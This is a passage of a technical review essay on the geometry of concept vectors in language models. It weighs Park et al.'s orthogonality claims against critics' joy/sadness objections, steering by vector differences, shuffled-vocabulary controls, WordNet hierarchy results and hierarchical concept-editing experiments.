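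In the footnote about the random parent, Lee and colleagues write that the observation about random concepts "later weakened" the claims of orthogonality under the causal inner product. They don't discuss the split-sample control, the only added baseline where real and random vectors differ for a reason that involves meaning. Their survey still lists Park et al.'s paper as empirical evidence that language models represent concepts linearly. The two judgements are compatible because a category can have its own direction without that direction being orthogonal to the vectors that lead from the category to its subcategories.

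## Opposites, siblings and steering: what structure remains

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also bases an objection on its lists of emotion words. Joy and sadness are opposites, so the paper expected their vectors to point in opposite directions, but it found that the joy words pointed neither way along the sadness axis. The critics concluded that a transformation that puts opposites at right angles "makes steering both ways impossible".

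### Should joy and sadness point in opposite directions?

Park et al.'s theory predicts no such lean. Their sadness vector should give every sadness word a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0, so "delight" and "toaster" both get 0. If joy words had negative scores, adding the sadness vector to the final state would make "delight" less likely relative to "toaster". Under the theory, their relative likelihood shouldn't change, because neither is a sadness word.

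The plot also gives no information about the joy vector, because the critics never estimated one. Kiho Park pointed this out in the October 2024 reply and estimated the vector from the critics' word lists. The cosine between joy and sadness was 0.2246, and the cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.6818.

Only the cosine between joy and sadness, 0.2246, is informative. Once we know it, the other cosine depends only on the ratio of the two vectors' lengths, and 0.6818 means that the joy vector is about 12% shorter than the sadness vector. Two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71 for this second cosine, by the same calculation as for random parents but with the sign reversed.

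A cosine of 0.2246 is about ten standard deviations above the average for two random directions. But Park's comment reports no shuffled control for it, and the similarity could come from words that appear in both lists. It could also come from traits that common English words share and that set them apart from the word fragments and other languages that make up much of Gemma's vocabulary. Comparing joy with an unrelated concept such as kitchen utensils would help to settle this.

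Park et al.'s framework leads us to expect this sign. Joy and sadness are siblings under emotion, so each vector is the emotion vector plus a step perpendicular to it. Suppose the emotion vector has length 3, both steps have length 2, and the steps are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of joy and sadness is then 9 − 2 = 7 and their squared lengths are both 13, so their cosine is 0.54, which is positive even though the steps point in partly opposite directions.

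In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the layers of language and vision models. Sibling concepts had positive cosines, but the steps from the parent to two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30. Arithmetic may explain some of that negative cosine. If a parent's vector is the average of its k children's vectors, the steps to the children sum to zero, and if the steps are equally long, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four children. Negative cosines between these steps are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned which concepts are opposites.

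Other researchers have found an axis from negative to positive emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cites two examples. Tigges and colleagues found a single direction for positive and negative sentiment. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the main axes were pleasantness and intensity. These findings are compatible with a positive cosine between joy and sadness, because the search for main axes normally starts by subtracting the average vector. Subtracting the midpoint of any two vectors from both makes them exactly opposite, whatever the angle between them was before.

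### Steering uses a difference

Adding the difference ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness steers a model from sadness to joy. This is Corollary 6 in Park et al., and the critics also mention the rule in their summary of the method. If the vectors behave as the theory requires, adding the difference raises the log-odds of a joy word over a sadness word by the sum of the two vectors' squared lengths, and subtracting it lowers them by the same amount. Steering both ways is therefore possible even when joy and sadness are exactly perpendicular. Subtracting the sadness vector alone doesn't produce joy, because it makes sadness words rarer without favouring joy words over unrelated ones.

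Steering along a difference is also common practice. For example, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering along the direction between joy and anger, but warns that the straight line between them may cross a region of the space that the model never encounters.

One of the critics wrote under the short post that Park's group had argued by email that joy and sadness are causally separable and that some contexts should make both more likely, so we shouldn't expect their directions to be opposite. The critic added that the critics' team was still concerned about what this meant for steering. As relayed, the email argument fits poorly with the argument from siblings. If joy and sadness are causally separable, their cosine should be 0, whereas a shared emotion component would make 0.22 unsurprising.

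Later work by Park's group gives a reason to worry about steering that doesn't depend on whether opposites are perpendicular. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a concept's probe vector to the final state can shift probability to unrelated tokens. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs such as "maintain" to third-person forms such as "maintains", the probability of the unrelated token "to" rose a lot along the way. Their remedy, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the average unembedding vector that the model predicts, instead of to the final state. They prove that, given a correct probe, this reaches the target with the least possible change to everything else.

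### What shuffling destroys

Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words preserves the right angles on full word lists, but not two other results in Park and colleagues' paper.

One test uses held-out words, which score close to 1 on their concept's vector in the real model. After shuffling they score close to 0, because the average of 70 random vectors carries no information about a 71st. The same contrast appears for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B. This contrast means that the words in most WordNet categories have something in common that the model represents, and that a sample of them is enough to find it.

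Held-out words can score high even when the shared part is small. If a concept vector is the plain average of 70 words whose average cosine with one another is 0.05, a held-out word scores about 0.79. With an average cosine of 0.01, it still scores about 0.41. (This calculation is not in the paper, which estimates concept vectors with discriminant analysis.) The test is therefore very good at detecting a common component, but it is a poor measure of how much of each word's vector that component accounts for.

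In the real model, the cosine between two concept vectors is higher when the concepts are closer in WordNet, so siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" are similar. After shuffling, siblings are nearly perpendicular. Parents and children still look similar, but only because their lists share words, so their similarity is poor evidence of anything learned. For plain averages of random vectors, the cosine between a child and its parent is the square root of the ratio of their list sizes, which is 0.71 for a child with half of its parent's words.

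Sibling similarity also addresses an alternative explanation of the held-out test, that the result reflects what English nouns have in common rather than the meaning of each category. Shuffling replaces English nouns with arbitrary tokens, so it removes both. But all the concepts in the noun comparison consist of English nouns. A component common to all of them would raise the cosines of all pairs, not just those close together in the WordNet tree, so it wouldn't make the similarities follow the tree.

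None of this requires right angles. A shared parent component with perpendicular steps would make siblings similar, but any arrangement that gives words with related meanings similar vectors would do the same.

### The steering table

Park and colleagues also tested whether steering along the difference between two parent concepts, such as plant and animal, leaves the log-odds between child categories unchanged. They took the difference between the two concept vectors, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the final state. They then computed the change in log-odds for every pair of words from the two parent lists, and for every pair from two child categories. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over pairs.

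| Push | Change for the target pairs | Child contrast | Change for the child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The changes for the child pairs are close to zero on average, as the theory predicts, but they vary from pair to pair. Their standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically change by a factor of about three, in either direction. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so for two tokens drawn at random, any push of length 1 changes the log-odds with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The push from plant to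 animal therefore changes the odds between mammals and reptiles about as much as an arbitrary push changes the odds between arbitrary tokens.

Each change is a dot product between vectors, computed without generating any text, and is the same for every prompt. The table is another measurement of the geometry, and it has no shuffled control.

That control matters because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from the full lists and then evaluated them on the same words. With two separate lists of N random words, plain averages as concept vectors and d = 2,048 dimensions, each word has a dot product of about d/N with its own list's average and about zero with the other's. After scaling, the expected change for the target pairs is √(2d/N), which is 6.4 for lists of 100 words. For child pairs the expected change is zero, because both words are on the same parent list and are affected equally.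 Random lists would therefore reproduce the pattern in the first row, and lists of about 156 words would give 5.13.

The other two rows are harder to explain this way. Park and colleagues used only concepts with at least 50 words, and for two lists of 50 the formula gives 9.05, below 9.83 and well below 14.42. The excess may come from what scientists or contestants have in common in the trained model. It may also come from discriminant analysis, which can fit the words on a list more closely than a plain average does. Comparing a table computed from held-out words with its shuffled version would separate these two explanations.

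### A taxonomy from word counts

Nava and Wyart derive the similarity between related words' vectors from the assumption behind their artificial vectors, that how often two words occur together depends only on their distance in WordNet. In word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from its neighbours in text, the dot product of two vectors roughly matches how much more often than chance the words occur together. Under Nava and Wyart's assumption, the WordNet tree therefore determines the dot products, and through them the geometry of the vectors.

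Four words are enough to see what follows. Let flower and tree be siblings under plant, and bird and fish siblings under animal. Each word has a dot product of a with itself, b with its sibling and c with its two cousins, where a > b > c > 0. The principal components, meaning the directions along which the words differ most, come from the eigenvectors of this table of dot products:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue a + b + 2c, treats all four words alike.
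- (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue a + b − 2c, separates plants from animals.
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both with eigenvalue a − b, separate flower from tree and bird from fish.

Since b is greater than c, the split between plants and animals always has a larger eigenvalue than the splits within them. Nava and Wyart prove that this generalizes to regular trees of any depth, where the main components separate the large branches before the small ones. This prediction is more specific than a prediction of right angles, and it applies to any vectors that reflect word counts, including ones that don't come from a language model.

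They tested it on the small binary trees from WordNet by measuring how much the main components of the actual vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. The main test used trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 root concepts. The overlap was well above a shuffled baseline for both Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors and word2vec-style vectors built from word counts in Wikipedia. Trees of seven words, which allowed 144 roots, gave a similar result for most roots.

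They also used a stricter control than any in the original dispute. They kept the 15 vectors of each tree and shuffled only their positions, rather than drawing replacement vectors from the whole vocabulary. Each shuffled tree has the same organisms with the same similarities, so a general resemblance among organism words can't produce the overlap. The real arrangement still did better. This is strong evidence that Gemma's unembedding vectors reflect the order of the hierarchy and not only its subject matter.

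Nava and Wyart call hierarchical geometry "real and robust" but argue that it doesn't need exactly perpendicular concept directions. They also write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments show that word counts are enough to produce this geometry, but don't rule out other pressures from training a language model. They say that extending the theory to transformers remains a challenge.

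### Hierarchy inside the model

The overlap was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, although still above the baselines. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied such layers in four Llama and Qwen models and tested whether the models use the hierarchical structure there. They learned linear maps between the internal vectors of children and parents, such as Osaka and Japan, and derived a vector for each parent. To change a prediction, they subtracted one parent's vector and added another's, as one would to steer from sadness to joy. They counted the edit as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

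In Llama 3.1 8B, these edits succeeded in 57% of cases for organisms and 67% for places, compared with 18% and 42% for edits using plain averages of the children's vectors. One edit made the model call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, while another failed to turn LeBron James into a tennis player. Unlike Park et al.'s table, these results measure a running model's predictions on specific prompts, and they show that differences between sibling vectors can change those predictions.

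The success rate varied a lot. For organisms it was only 12% in Qwen3 14B, although the parent vectors still identified the right parent in about 80% of cases. Vectors learned in one domain, such as places, often identified parents in another but were much worse at changing predictions there. A hierarchy in a model's vectors therefore does not prove that the model relies on it in that form. Sakata and colleagues also do not test the right angles, because they scale every parent vector to length 1, and the angle between a parent and the step to its child depends on the lengths of the parent and child vectors.
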